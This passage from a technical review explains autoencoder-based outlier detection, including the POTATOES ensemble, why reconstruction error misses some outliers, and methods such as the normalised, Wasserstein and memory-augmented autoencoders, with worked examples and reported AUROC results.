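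Randomly removing connections makes the networks differ, but removing too many also makes each one less accurate. *Unsupervised Boosting-based Autoencoder Ensembles for Outlier Detection* (Sarvari, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2019) criticised RandNet's balance between diversity and accuracy, and proposed a boosting ensemble, which trains its members in sequence instead of independently. A more basic limit is that networks trained on the same outliers for long enough can all learn to copy them, and combining their errors will then not reveal the outliers.

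### POTATOES

Lorbeer and Botler avoid this by giving each network different data. Their method, POTATOES, short for Partitioning Overfitting Autoencoder Ensemble, uses no regularisation at all:

1. Choose c, the largest number of similar inputs that could still count as a cluster of outliers.
2. Divide the data at random into k = c + 1 parts of equal size.
3. Train a separate autoencoder on each part, without regularisation, until it overfits.
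4. Compute the reconstruction error of every input under all k autoencoders, and use the largest as its score.

A cluster of at most c outliers cannot have a member in all c + 1 parts, so at least one autoencoder trains without any input from that cluster. Nothing in its training data would place its learned manifold near them. Taking the maximum error ensures that the score is at least as high as this network's error. Inliers in a dense region have similar inputs in every part, so all the networks should reconstruct them well and even their largest error should be small.

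With c = 2, for example, the data are split into three parts. If two similar outliers fall into different parts, two of the networks may reconstruct both almost perfectly, but the third was trained on neither. Taking the maximum of the three errors keeps the third network's error in full, whereas averaging would dilute it.

The choice of c matters less than the guarantee implies, because larger clusters also tend to miss at least one part. With five parts, a cluster of five outliers has a member in every part only about 4% of the time, and a cluster of ten about 52% of the time. But the same calculation applies to inliers, so POTATOES cannot distinguish a rare kind of inlier from a small cluster of outliers. If a kind of inlier appears only ten times in the data, there is a 48% chance that at least one network trains without it and gives it a high score. POTATOES therefore needs enough data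 for each part to cover every region where inliers occur.

Lorbeer and Botler tested the method in 2020 on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used four groups of 50 datasets. The datasets in each group had the same inliers, all from one class, but different outliers, which were random images from the other nine classes and made up 0.5% of the data. They compared the method with a single regularised autoencoder of the same design, with a code of 32 values. The table gives the mean average precision, which would be about 0.005 for a random ranking.

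| Inliers | Regularised autoencoder | POTATOES | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.580 | 0.682 | < 0.001 |
| Digit 1 | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.27 |
| T-shirts and tops | 0.044 | 0.083 | < 0.001 |
| Trousers | 0.360 | 0.435 | < 0.001 |

The improvement was significant in every group except the digit 1, where the regularised autoencoder was already good. On T-shirts and tops, the score nearly doubled but remained very low, so most top-ranked images were still false alarms.

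The regularised autoencoder had an unusual advantage because Lorbeer and Botler tuned its regularisation with the true labels. But their choice of k = 5 for POTATOES also used information that a user would not normally have. They knew that each dataset contained slightly more than 30 outliers from nine classes, so they expected clusters of three or four. They say that in practice an expert in the application has to supply c.

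A further experiment on 30 of the datasets with zeros as inliers shows that the partition is essential. Five unregularised autoencoders trained on all the data and combined by the same maximum performed badly. Each had been trained on every outlier, so taking the maximum did not help. Five regularised autoencoders trained on all the data did much better, but were still significantly worse than POTATOES. An ensemble of five POTATOES models, each with its own random partition, performed best. This fits the role of chance in the method, since an unlucky partition can leave a few inliers without similar inputs in one of the parts.

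POTATOES needs little computation compared with other ensembles. Each network trains on only 1/k of the data, so training all of them takes about as much computation as training a single autoencoder, although overfitting can take more passes. Lorbeer and Botler note that POTATOES resembles a nearest-neighbour detector, because an input scores well only if every part contains something like it. Its training time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, unlike that of an exact nearest-neighbour search.

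The partition guarantees only that at least one network has not trained on a given small cluster of outliers. The cluster gets a high score only if that network also reconstructs it poorly, and flexible autoencoders sometimes reconstruct outliers well without having trained on them.

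## Why outliers absent from training can still be copied well

An autoencoder trained only on inliers can still copy outliers well, even with a narrow bottleneck. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes do this, and advises against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. Outliers can escape detection in several ways, and a setting that prevents one may have no effect on another, or make it worse.

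### Points far out in a familiar direction

The proof by Bouman and Heskes that PCA copies some distant points perfectly is short. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are the principal directions that PCA keeps. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so VᵀV = I. For data with mean zero, the copy of x is

r(x) = VVᵀx.

Take any list of d numbers, c, and form the input a = Vc. Its copy is

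r(a) = VVᵀVc = Vc = a,

so its error is zero. The distance of a from the origin equals the length of c. If every inlier lies within a distance R of the origin, a is at least ‖c‖ − R away from all of them, and c can be as long as we like.

When the inliers lie on the line y = x, V has the single column (1/√2, 1/√2), and c = 100√2 gives the earlier example, a = (100, 100). If all the inliers are within 2 units of the origin, this outlier is more than 139 units from the nearest one, yet its error is zero. An inlier that measurement noise has pushed off the line to (1, 1.2) has a squared error of 0.02, so PCA ranks it as more anomalous than the outlier. A fully trained linear autoencoder computes the same projection, so it fails on the same outliers. Adding bias terms doesn't help, because the best ones only subtract the mean and add it back.

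Nonlinear networks can also copy outliers well. A ReLU unit leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the inliers lie on the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). An autoencoder with a single ReLU unit can use the code t = max(0, (x + y)/2 + 1) and the copy (t − 1, t − 1), which reproduces every inlier exactly. It also reproduces (100, 100) exactly, because the unit's input is still positive, so reconstruction error misses this outlier. For (−100, −100), the unit outputs zero and the copy is (−1, −1), giving a squared error of 19,602 that makes the outlier easy to detect.

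Larger ReLU networks also become linear far from the data, because they have finitely many units, and along any straight path outwards those units eventually stop switching on or off. An outlier there is copied well only if the output moves almost exactly as far as the input. If the output moves 0.99 units for each unit the input moves, an outlier 10 units beyond the inliers has a squared error of only 0.01, but at 100 units the squared error is 1. A trained network is therefore more likely to have a long strip of low error than an endless one.

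### ReLU and sigmoid networks in two dimensions

Bouman and Heskes looked for such strips by training small autoencoders on three two-dimensional datasets and mapping the error over the surrounding plane. The inliers were one Gaussian cluster, two Gaussian clusters, or a noisy parabola, with 100 points per distribution. Most of the networks had five units on either side of a one-value code. For the parabola, they also trained a larger network with layers of 100 and 20 units on either side of the code.

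With ReLU units and a single cluster, a region well outside the data had almost no error, less than much of the area the inliers occupied. The error rose somewhat in the opposite direction but remained low enough to cause problems. Around the parabola, both the small and the large network copied even larger regions almost perfectly. With two clusters, the error was also low in an area between them. Bouman and Heskes suspect that training had barely changed the starting weights of the units responsible for that area.

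Sigmoid units, whose output levels off towards 0 and 1, did better. With one cluster, the region of low error ended roughly where the data did. With two clusters, however, the error along a line between them was lower than for many inliers, though not all.

The sigmoid's levelling off explains why distant points were no longer a problem. The last hidden layer can only output values between 0 and 1, so the decoder's outputs lie in a bounded region, and the error must grow as an input moves far away from it. This bound does not ensure a large error for points between clusters. The error grows at a distance because the sigmoid levels off, not because it is smooth. Bouman and Heskes draw a broader distinction between functions with a kink, such as ReLU, and smooth ones, such as the sigmoid, but softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is smooth and almost linear for large x, so a network built from it can extrapolate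 like a ReLU network. Deep networks that use sigmoids throughout are also hard to train.

### Generated images that fool the network

Image networks usually end in a sigmoid layer, which keeps every output pixel in its valid range, so an outlier cannot go undetected just by having very large values. Bouman and Heskes tested whether such a network can still reconstruct some outliers well. They trained a small convolutional autoencoder with a two-value code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They then decoded a grid of codes into images and passed each image through the whole autoencoder.

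The image at the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the training images, shared some strokes with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the best-copied training image had an error of 8.47. These errors must be sums over pixels, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and their average squared error cannot exceed 1. A second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, copied a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for its best-copied training image.

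These gaps exaggerate the danger a little. The generated images came from the decoder, so they lie exactly on the learned manifold. Real digits have more detail than two numbers can encode, so even the best copy of a real digit loses something. The experiment proves that the network cannot detect some outliers, but not that such images are common in practice. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the 4, 5 and 7 network and measured an AUROC of 0.866 against the other seven digits, so a network that cannot detect some outliers can still rank most real ones correctly.

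Low reconstruction error away from most of the training codes is sometimes appropriate. In the network trained on the digits 0 and 1, one such area corresponded to a 1 written at a steep diagonal, which is unusual but still a 1. Someone has to look at the image to tell harmless generalisation from a missed outlier.

Bouman and Heskes also report that whether the failure appeared depended on the random seed and on which digits served as inliers. Some regions of low error disappeared in one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and came back in the next. This makes them more concerned, because a network can seem to work, and without outliers nobody can tell whether it will fail later. They recommend at least searching for inputs that a trained network copies too well. A grid search is enough when the code has two values. For larger codes they suggest gradient-based search, which they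 did not test.

### Gaps between clusters

Reconstruction error can be low between two clusters because the learned manifold is connected. The decoder is a continuous function, and the possible codes form an unbroken line or space. If the manifold passes through both clusters, it must therefore also cross the gap between them. The crossing may be curved, and only outliers close to it can escape detection, but no choice of latent dimension can remove the crossing.

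In 2021, Yoon and colleagues demonstrated this by training an autoencoder with a one-value code on points from two separate patches of the plane. Some outliers in the middle of the gap between the patches had smaller reconstruction errors than some inliers. An ordinary autoencoder trained on eight Gaussian clusters also had low errors between the clusters.

With one-dimensional inputs, even a good autoencoder has this problem. Suppose the data form two clusters, and the autoencoder moves inputs near either end of the gap between them towards the nearer cluster. The movement r(x) − x is then negative at the left end of the gap and positive at the right end, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and the network copies that point perfectly. The undetected midpoint in the earlier two-Gaussian calculation is an example, but the argument requires neither Gaussian data nor a particular training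 method.

### New combinations of familiar parts

An outlier can also consist of pieces that are all common in the training data. Yoon and colleagues tested such outliers in 2021 with an autoencoder trained on all ten handwritten digits. They made half-digits by blacking out the top or bottom of a digit, and chimeras by joining the top of one digit to the bottom of another with a blank strip between them. The AUROC was 0.523 for half-digits, barely above chance, and 0.761 for chimeras, compared with 0.885 for characters from other alphabets and close to 1 for pictures of clothing.

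Familiar parts may not be the only reason for the poor result on half-digits. A half-digit has roughly half the ink of a full digit, so if the network copied every stroke equally well, most half-digits would have smaller total errors than full digits, and the AUROC would be well below 0.5. The actual AUROC of 0.523 suggests that the network copied the strokes of half-digits less accurately, but that there were too few strokes to raise the total error much above that of full digits. Chimeras have about as much ink as ordinary digits, so they are a better test of recombination.

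Yoon and colleagues also left out one digit at a time and used it as the outlier. The mean AUROC was 0.677, but individual scores were only 0.537 for the digit 9, 0.542 for 7 and 0.131 for 1. They point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, so the remaining digits already contain the necessary strokes. The ranking was reversed for the digit 1, which has very little ink.

The latent dimension made a large difference to whether the network detected the 9s:

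| Latent dimension | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.626 | 0.748 | **0.825** | 0.614 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.546 | 0.556 |

Yoon and colleagues suspect that a wide code describes an image piece by piece, using many values together. It could then represent a loop at the top with a straight stroke below, even if no training image had both. A narrow code would have to represent whole digits, which would make new combinations harder to express. The drop between 8 and 16 values fits this explanation, but Yoon and colleagues did not examine what the code values represented.

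### Images simpler than the training data

The most extreme failures in Yoon and colleagues' 2021 experiments came from outliers with less detail than the inliers. They trained autoencoders on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and from a reduced version of ImageNet. The AUROC against five types of outlier was:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 inliers | ImageNet inliers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.005 |
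| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.175 | 0.102 |
| Faces | 0.655 | 0.325 |
| Clothing | 0.650 | 0.915 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 means the ranking is almost completely reversed. A monitoring system with a threshold on this score would miss the grey images and raise false alarms on detailed photographs. Random noise was still easy to detect, so the network had not learned to copy everything.

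Suppose an autoencoder's code holds only the average brightness of a two-pixel image, so the copy sets both pixels to that average. An inlier with pixels 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.4, with a squared error of 0.08. A plain outlier with both pixels at 0.4 has zero error, because squared error measures the detail lost in copying and this image has no detail to lose.

Whether the ranking reverses on house numbers can evidently depend on the choice of network. An ordinary autoencoder that Yong and Brintrup tested on the same pair of datasets in 2022 scored well above chance.

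### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed several general explanations for why autoencoders reconstruct some outliers well. The best known is that the network learns the identity mapping, but this cannot explain failures in networks with two-value codes. The other explanations are easier to reconcile because each covers a different group of outliers.

In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) explains an outlier's error by where its code lies. Suppose the decoder turns every code that an inlier can have into an inlier. If an outlier has one of those codes, its copy is an inlier, so its error is at least the squared distance to the nearest inlier. If its code lies elsewhere, this minimum is not guaranteed. The point (100, 100) has such a code, far outside the range of the inliers' codes. Zhou gives the example of an image of all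 zeros, which a network without bias terms always copies perfectly.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate decoder. If the decoder copies inliers badly, their reconstruction errors can exceed an outlier's distance from the nearest inlier. Zhou therefore wants the set of allowed codes to be as small as possible while still letting the network reproduce the inliers, which is another form of the trade-off between underfitting and overfitting.

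Bouman and Heskes cite Zhou for the narrower idea that outliers produce weak activations. A classifier often responds less strongly to unfamiliar images, so the features it computes for them are smaller. An autoencoder that copies these features tends to make smaller errors on them. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving every input value exactly halves every output value, which cuts the squared error to a quarter. More generally, Zhou shows that an upper limit on the error grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input. The argument about weak activations applies to autoencoders that copy a classifier's features. It does not explain why autoencoders that copy raw pixels miss outliers, although the same scaling can reduce the error on dark images.

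In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) favour the explanation that outliers share low-level features with the training data. They studied variational autoencoders with several levels of code, where the lowest level holds fine detail and the highest holds the image's general content. They trained one model on clothing and another on digits, then gave both the same images. The two models' features were strongly correlated in the early layers and much less so in the later ones. This suggests that edges and strokes are much the same whatever the training data.

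An experiment by Havtorn and colleagues tests more directly than a correlation can whether these features cause the good copies. The model trained on clothing copied digits surprisingly well when it used all the levels of code. When the researchers discarded the lowest levels and let the model fill them in from the higher ones, the copies of digits began to look like clothing. In a model trained on faces, sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. The lower levels therefore held the detail needed for accurate copies. The result does not transfer directly to an autoencoder with a single narrow code, which has no separate lower level to discard, but it supports the idea that networks reuse familiar parts.

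Image complexity offers another explanation. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020) found that models that assign a probability to each image tended to give simpler images higher probabilities. Havtorn and colleagues describe the Serrà group's correction as comparing the model with an ordinary lossless compression program, which measures how simple an image is regardless of the training data. No single compression program is best for every type of outlier.

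That work concerned probabilities, not reconstruction errors, though the grey images suggest that the same bias affects both. However, a simple outlier escapes detection only if the decoder can reproduce it. When Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits in 2021, it detected plain grey images with an AUROC of 0.934, although they are simpler than any digit. Most of them are much brighter than the black background of a digit, so the decoder had probably never had to produce anything like them.

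### The Pursuit of Subspaces analysis

Yamaç and colleagues published a more general account in September 2026. It builds on the Pursuit of Subspaces (PoS) hypothesis, an idealised description of what a successful network does. In this description, the inliers lie on several low-dimensional surfaces, such as one for each digit, and the autoencoder moves each input to the nearest point on them by removing only the part perpendicular to them. Deeper layers repeat the process on the codes.

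Each surface looks like a flat subspace up close. Yamaç and colleagues compare three sets built from these subspaces. The union contains every point on at least one subspace, the meet contains only the points common to all of them, and the join contains all sums of points from different subspaces.

Suppose one kind of inlier lies on the x-axis of three-dimensional space and another on the y-axis. The meet is then the origin, the union is the two axes, and the join is the whole plane z = 0. The table gives the distance from three points to each set:

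| Point | Join | Union | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier (5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Outlier (3, 3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 4.24 |
| Outlier (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the learned manifold is the union and the network always returns the nearest point, these distances are the unsquared reconstruction errors. Inliers then have zero error and every outlier off the two axes has positive error, which is the paper's condition for success. The paper also proves that the union is the best target. Any learned manifold that contains all the inliers must contain the union, and adding points to a set cannot increase its distance from an outlier.

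When the manifold grows towards the join, it causes what Yamaç and colleagues call join blindness. The outlier (3, 3, 0) combines a part of each kind of inlier, and its reconstruction error falls to zero. If all the outliers lie in the join and the network copies everything there, the AUROC is 0.5. A linear autoencoder cannot avoid join blindness. If it can output a point on each axis, it can also output their sum, so only a nonlinear network can cover the union without also covering the join.

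Too little capacity causes the opposite problem, meet preference, in which the network keeps what all kinds of inlier share and drops what is specific to each. The paper proves this for linear autoencoders when M kinds of inlier are equally common and their specific directions are perpendicular. A specific direction with variance s contributes only s/M to the variance of the whole dataset, so the network learns a shared direction first if its variance is greater than s/M. With ten kinds of inlier, the network learns a shared direction with variance 1 before specific directions with variance 5, because each of those contributes only 0.5. With two kinds, each would contribute 2.5, and the network would learn them first. In the table, a network that keeps only the meet gives the inlier a larger error than both outliers, but Yamaç and colleagues point out that the effect on AUROC depends on which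 outliers occur.

Three small autoencoders, trained on inliers from two lines, illustrate the theory. A linear network with two code values learned the join of the lines and had an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU network, also with two code values, came close to learning their union and had an AUROC of 1.000. A linear network with one code value copied everything badly and had an AUROC of 0.422. The first two networks had the same latent dimension, so latent dimension alone did not determine the result.

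The theory explains recombined parts better than distant points. Bouman and Heskes' outlier (100, 100) lies on the line that contains the inliers, so its distance to the union is zero. Yamaç and colleagues treat such extrapolation as a case of an overly broad learned manifold, but a theorem about complete subspaces does not determine where along the line the inliers end. The theory also assumes that the network returns the nearest point. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary autoencoders need not do this. An input midway between two surfaces can have two nearest points, and a continuous network cannot jump from one to the other.

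Yamaç and colleagues' experiment on the digits 4, 5 and 7 supports part of the account. The autoencoder had a nine-value code and an extra inner stage that is part of their proposed remedy. At thresholds that together flagged about 5% of inliers, the image error flagged 88% of 8s but only 12% of 1s. They attribute the missed 1s to join blindness. However, the 12% is based on the errors of the final copies, made after the inner stage, and many of those copies of 1s looked more like 7s. Turning a 1 into something like a 7 evidently produces little squared error, so the small amount of ink in a 1 is probably part of the reason the 1s were missed.

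### Which failures regularisation reduces

Yoon and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder with denoising and variational ones in 2021, all with the same network architecture and all scored by reconstruction error. The AUROCs show how unevenly regularisation helps:

| Inliers | Outliers | Plain | Denoising | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits | Remaining digit (mean of ten) | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.839 |
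| Digits except 9 | 9 | 0.537 | 0.625 | 0.721 |
| Digits except 1 | 1 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.391 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Both methods improved the average result on held-out digits, the variational autoencoder by a lot. A narrower code also helped with the digit 9, up to a point. Regularisation can therefore reduce the copying of new combinations, but it made practically no difference on house numbers and plain grey images. The comparison does not isolate the strength of regularisation, because Yoon and colleagues chose the latent dimension separately for each method, using a different set of outliers.

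More regularisation can make the bias towards simple images worse. In the two-pixel example, a network that copied both brightness and contrast would give every image zero error and have an AUROC of 0.5. Limiting the code to brightness raises the inliers' errors but leaves the plain image's error at zero, so the AUROC drops to 0.

Yamaç and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind with blurred photographs. They used a large pretrained variational autoencoder whose code has about one forty-eighth as many values as the image. Its squared error on the most strongly blurred images was about one-ninth of its error on the sharp originals, and the AUROC was 0.035. A plain autoencoder with a much larger code copied sharp and blurred images almost equally well and had an AUROC of 0.572. The two networks also differed in size and training data, so code size may not be the only cause of the difference.

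For distant points, the type of regularisation matters more than the amount. PCA can reconstruct distant outliers well at every latent dimension, even when it keeps a single direction. Weight decay helps by making the error grow with distance. Sigmoid units in the last hidden layer help more because they bound the decoder's outputs.

Noise can shrink the blind spot between two clusters but not remove it. In the one-dimensional case that Zeno and colleagues solved, with training values at −3 and 3 and noise of up to 1 unit, the squared error is below 0.01 on a stretch 0.4 units wide around the midpoint. With noise of up to 2 units, the network's output has to change more steeply between the two values, which narrows the stretch to 0.1 units. Weight decay tends to widen the blind spot because it penalizes steep slopes.

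Some outliers are close to the inliers in pixel distance, and regularisation cannot change that. In the experiment on the digits 4, 5 and 7, combining the image error with the error of the inner stage still missed 87% of the 9s. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to the distance measure, since an outlier close to the inliers has a small error even if the learned manifold is exactly right.

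## Training methods that raise the error away from the data

Most regularisation limits how much an autoencoder can copy, but the loss still has no term for inputs away from the data. Some methods add such a term by generating or corrupting inputs and training the network not to reproduce them. Others change what the decoder receives, or supplement the reconstruction error with other information when scoring inputs.

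### Reconstruction error as an energy

The normalised autoencoder, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2021, turns reconstruction error into a probability model. Its density is

p(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω,

where e(x) is the reconstruction error and the temperature T controls how quickly density falls as the error grows. The constant Ω is the integral of exp(−e(x)/T) over all possible inputs, so the density integrates to one. The error now plays the role of an energy, and

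log p(x) = −e(x)/T − log Ω.

Ranking inputs by error gives the same order as ranking them by the model's density. In an ordinary denoising autoencoder, the error instead increases with the steepness of the log density.

Training maximises the likelihood of the inliers, which means minimising the average of e(x)/T plus log Ω. The first part is the usual loss. The second penalises the network for copying anything well, because every input with a low error adds to Ω. Nobody can compute Ω directly for images, but its gradient requires only samples from the model. With respect to the network's weights, the gradient of the whole loss is

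(1/T) · (E_data[∇e(x)] − E_model[∇e(x′)]),

where x is a training input and x′ is a sample from p. Each training step lowers the error of inliers and raises the error of whatever the network currently copies well. The two terms cancel once the model's density matches that of the data.

Suppose only three inputs are possible: an inlier with an error of 0, an outlier that the network also copies with an error of 0, and an outlier with an error of 3. With T = 1, the model gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. All the training data are at the inlier, so training lowers the error there with a weight of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. It raises the error at the two outliers with weights of 0.49 and 0.02. Training therefore raises the error mainly at outliers that the detector would otherwise miss.

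The linear case has an exact solution. When the code is at least as wide as the input, an ordinary linear autoencoder learns the identity, but Yoon and colleagues show that the normalised one becomes a Gaussian with the covariance of the training data. If the inliers have variance v in some direction, and v is above T/2, the copying factor there can be written as

c = 1 − √(T/(2v)).

An input k standard deviations from the mean then has a squared error of k²T/2, whatever the variance. With T = 2, an outlier four standard deviations from the mean along a direction with variance 100 has an error of 16, and an inlier one standard deviation from the mean along a direction with variance 2 has an error of 1, whereas weight decay gave the inlier the larger error.

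### Searching for well-copied inputs

The difficult part is drawing the samples x′. Yoon and colleagues use Langevin Monte Carlo, which repeats a small step towards lower error with some random noise ε added:

x ← x − λ∇e(x) + σε.

Here the gradient is with respect to the input, not the weights. After enough steps the samples follow p, but only a few dozen steps are practical during training, so the starting point matters. Samples that start at training inputs stay close to them and never reach distant regions that the autoencoder also reconstructs well. Samples that continue from the previous training step tend to cluster, and occasionally restarting them from random noise did not produce an accurate density either.

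An input with a small error must lie close to the learned manifold, so Yoon and colleagues start the search there. For handwritten digits, one training step goes roughly like this:

1. Take a starting code, usually one stored from an earlier search and occasionally a random one.
2. Move the code in 10 noisy steps that lower the reconstruction error of the image it decodes to.
3. Decode the result, then take 50 more noisy steps in the space of images.
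4. Lower the error on a batch of training digits and raise it on the images from the search.

The search mattered as much as the loss. In the 2021 experiments with one digit held out as the outlier, the normalised autoencoder reached a mean AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.677 for the plain autoencoder. With the two standard ways of starting the samples, the same loss gave only 0.679 and 0.682. In a shorter test with the digit 9 held out, removing the search among codes lowered the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.839, and not restricting the codes to a sphere lowered it to 0.662. The network also has to learn to copy digits first, since the AUROC was 0.552 without ordinary training beforehand.

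### Results of the normalised autoencoder

Detection improved for most of the known blind spots. The AUROC for the digit 1 rose from 0.131 to 0.919, and it was 0.999 for half-digits and 0.992 for chimeras. With CIFAR-10 photographs as inliers, the AUROC was 0.920 for house numbers and 0.963 for plain grey images, which the plain autoencoder had almost always given lower errors than the photographs. Simple images tend to lie on the learned manifold, where the search takes place.

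Yoon and colleagues also varied the latent dimension, using the digit 9 as the outlier:

| Latent dimension | Plain autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.550 |
| 8 | **0.825** | 0.723 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.525 | **0.926** |
| 64 | 0.506 | 0.884 |
| 128 | 0.546 | 0.830 |
| 256 | 0.556 | 0.732 |

The plain autoencoder does well only when the code dimension is near 8. The normalised autoencoder beats the plain one's best result at every dimension tested from 16 to 128, so the choice of dimension matters less. But it is worse than the plain one at dimensions 2 to 8, and at 256 it has lost much of its advantage. Yoon and colleagues do not explain the poor results at small dimensions. Perhaps a small code has so little capacity that raising the error of generated images also worsens the reconstruction of real digits.

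For every autoencoder, they chose the latent dimension that gave the highest AUROC on a separate set of outliers, which were grey images in the digit experiments and handwritten digits in the photograph experiments. The comparison is fair because they tuned the plain autoencoder the same way, but someone with no outliers could not repeat the procedure.

Training is also much slower. Each step of the search needs several backward passes, each of which takes about as much computation as a training step of an ordinary autoencoder. One epoch on the digits took 10 minutes on a single V100 graphics card, and the full schedule had 50 epochs. Scoring a new input is as fast as with an ordinary autoencoder.

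### The Wasserstein normalised autoencoder

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) applied the method to the search for semivisible jets, hypothetical sprays of particles in which some of the particles are dark matter and escape the detector. The inliers were simulated jets from events with top quarks, each described by eight features. A plain autoencoder with a six-value code improved at first, but its AUROC then fell back to about 0.5, no better than chance. Codes of five, four, three or two values gave much the same result, so narrowing the bottleneck did not help.

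The normalised autoencoder can diverge during training. Its loss is E₊ − E₋, where E₊ is the average error of the training inputs and E₋ that of the generated ones. Even when E₊ is as low as it can go, the loss can keep falling without limit as E₋ grows. In the CMS experiments, both errors eventually rose sharply. The steep errors produced huge steps in the search, which pushed the generated inputs to the edges of the permitted range. Yoon and colleagues had added a penalty on the squared errors of generated inputs to prevent such divergence.

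The collaboration first replaced the loss with log cosh(E₊ − E₋), which is smallest when the two averages are equal. Training became stable, but after about 4,000 epochs the AUROC began to fall while the difference stayed near zero. The network had started to copy inputs outside the data as well, and the two averages can stay equal when this happens. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, the generated inputs are 0 and 5, and all four have an error of 0.1. The difference E₊ − E₋ is zero, although the network copies 5 as well as it copies the training inputs.

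The Wasserstein distance does reveal it. This is the smallest average distance that the generated inputs would have to move to match the training inputs:

W = inf E‖x − x′‖,

where the infimum is over all ways of pairing the two sets. In the example, 0 stays put and 5 moves to 1, so W = (0 + 4)/2 = 2. In the CMS experiment, this distance rose sharply at about the time the AUROC began to fall. The collaboration therefore made it the training loss itself, sending gradients back through the whole search for generated inputs.

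The new version had none of the earlier instabilities. Its AUROC was highest where the Wasserstein distance was lowest, and it performed as well as or better than the other normalised autoencoders across a range of possible signals. Retraining from new random weights changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. It worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not need a bottleneck. It could also detect top-quark jets after training on semivisible ones, which is evidence that it does not simply flag whichever kind of jet is more complex.

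These results come from simulated data with eight features. Computing the distance takes about 90% of the training time and can make training ten times slower than for the normalised autoencoder. The distance is also hard to estimate in many dimensions. With n samples in d dimensions, the estimation error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), so halving it with eight features can take 256 times as much data. The collaboration suggests averaging one-dimensional distances along many projections, which avoids this problem, but did not test this.

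### A memory of normal patterns

A cheaper approach is to keep unusual codes from reaching the decoder. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (2019), Gong, Liu and colleagues do this with MemAE, which stores a list of typical codes m₁, m₂, and so on, and learns them along with its weights. The encoder's output serves only as a query. The decoder receives a weighted combination of the stored codes most similar to it,

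ẑ = Σ wᵢmᵢ,

where the weights are at least zero, add up to one, and are zero for most of the list.

The memory works well for outliers that lie far from the data in a direction in which the inliers vary. If the stored codes run from −2 to 2, no weighted average of them can fall outside that range, so an outlier with a code of 141 is reconstructed near the inliers and has a large error. The memory is less reliable for outliers in gaps between clusters. If the stored codes are −3 and 3, equal weights give 0, and the decoder can still produce the midpoint. Using only a few codes at a time makes such mixtures less likely but does not rule them out.

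MemAE's gains in later comparisons are modest. On the RSNA chest X-rays, it only slightly outperformed a plain autoencoder with the same latent dimension, and a narrower plain autoencoder beat both. Yoon and colleagues object that the memory also restricts the copying of inliers, so a normal input unlike any stored pattern can have a large error. MemAE's training code was unavailable, so they instead tested a vector-quantised autoencoder, which also limits the decoder to a finite set of learned codes. In 2021 its mean AUROC on held-out digits was 0.736, better than the plain autoencoder's but far below the normalised autoencoder's.

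### Scores that use the code

Another option is to leave the network as it is and check whether the code itself is unusual. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, point out that reconstruction error misses outliers that lie near the learned manifold but far from any inlier. They add a measure of how far the code z is from the codes of the training data:

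D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those codes. This Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations, allowing for correlations between code values. If the inliers' codes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the outlier (100, 100) has a code of about 141 and is 141 standard deviations out, even though PCA copies it perfectly.

Denouden and colleagues report that the combined score often improves on reconstruction error alone. It adds little computation, since the mean and covariance are computed only once, but the user must choose how to weight reconstruction error against Mahalanobis distance. A single mean also describes codes poorly when they form clusters. If two equal-sized clusters are centred at −3 and 3, the mean is 0, far from both. An outlier encoded at 0 can have zero reconstruction error and zero Mahalanobis distance, so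 the combined score can rank it as more normal than the data in either cluster.

Zong, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, fit a mixture of Gaussians to the code and the reconstruction error together. They train the autoencoder and the mixture jointly, because a code that allows good reconstruction may discard information needed to estimate the density. The outlier score is the negative log density under the mixture. Because the mixture can have several peaks, the score can be high in a gap between clusters.

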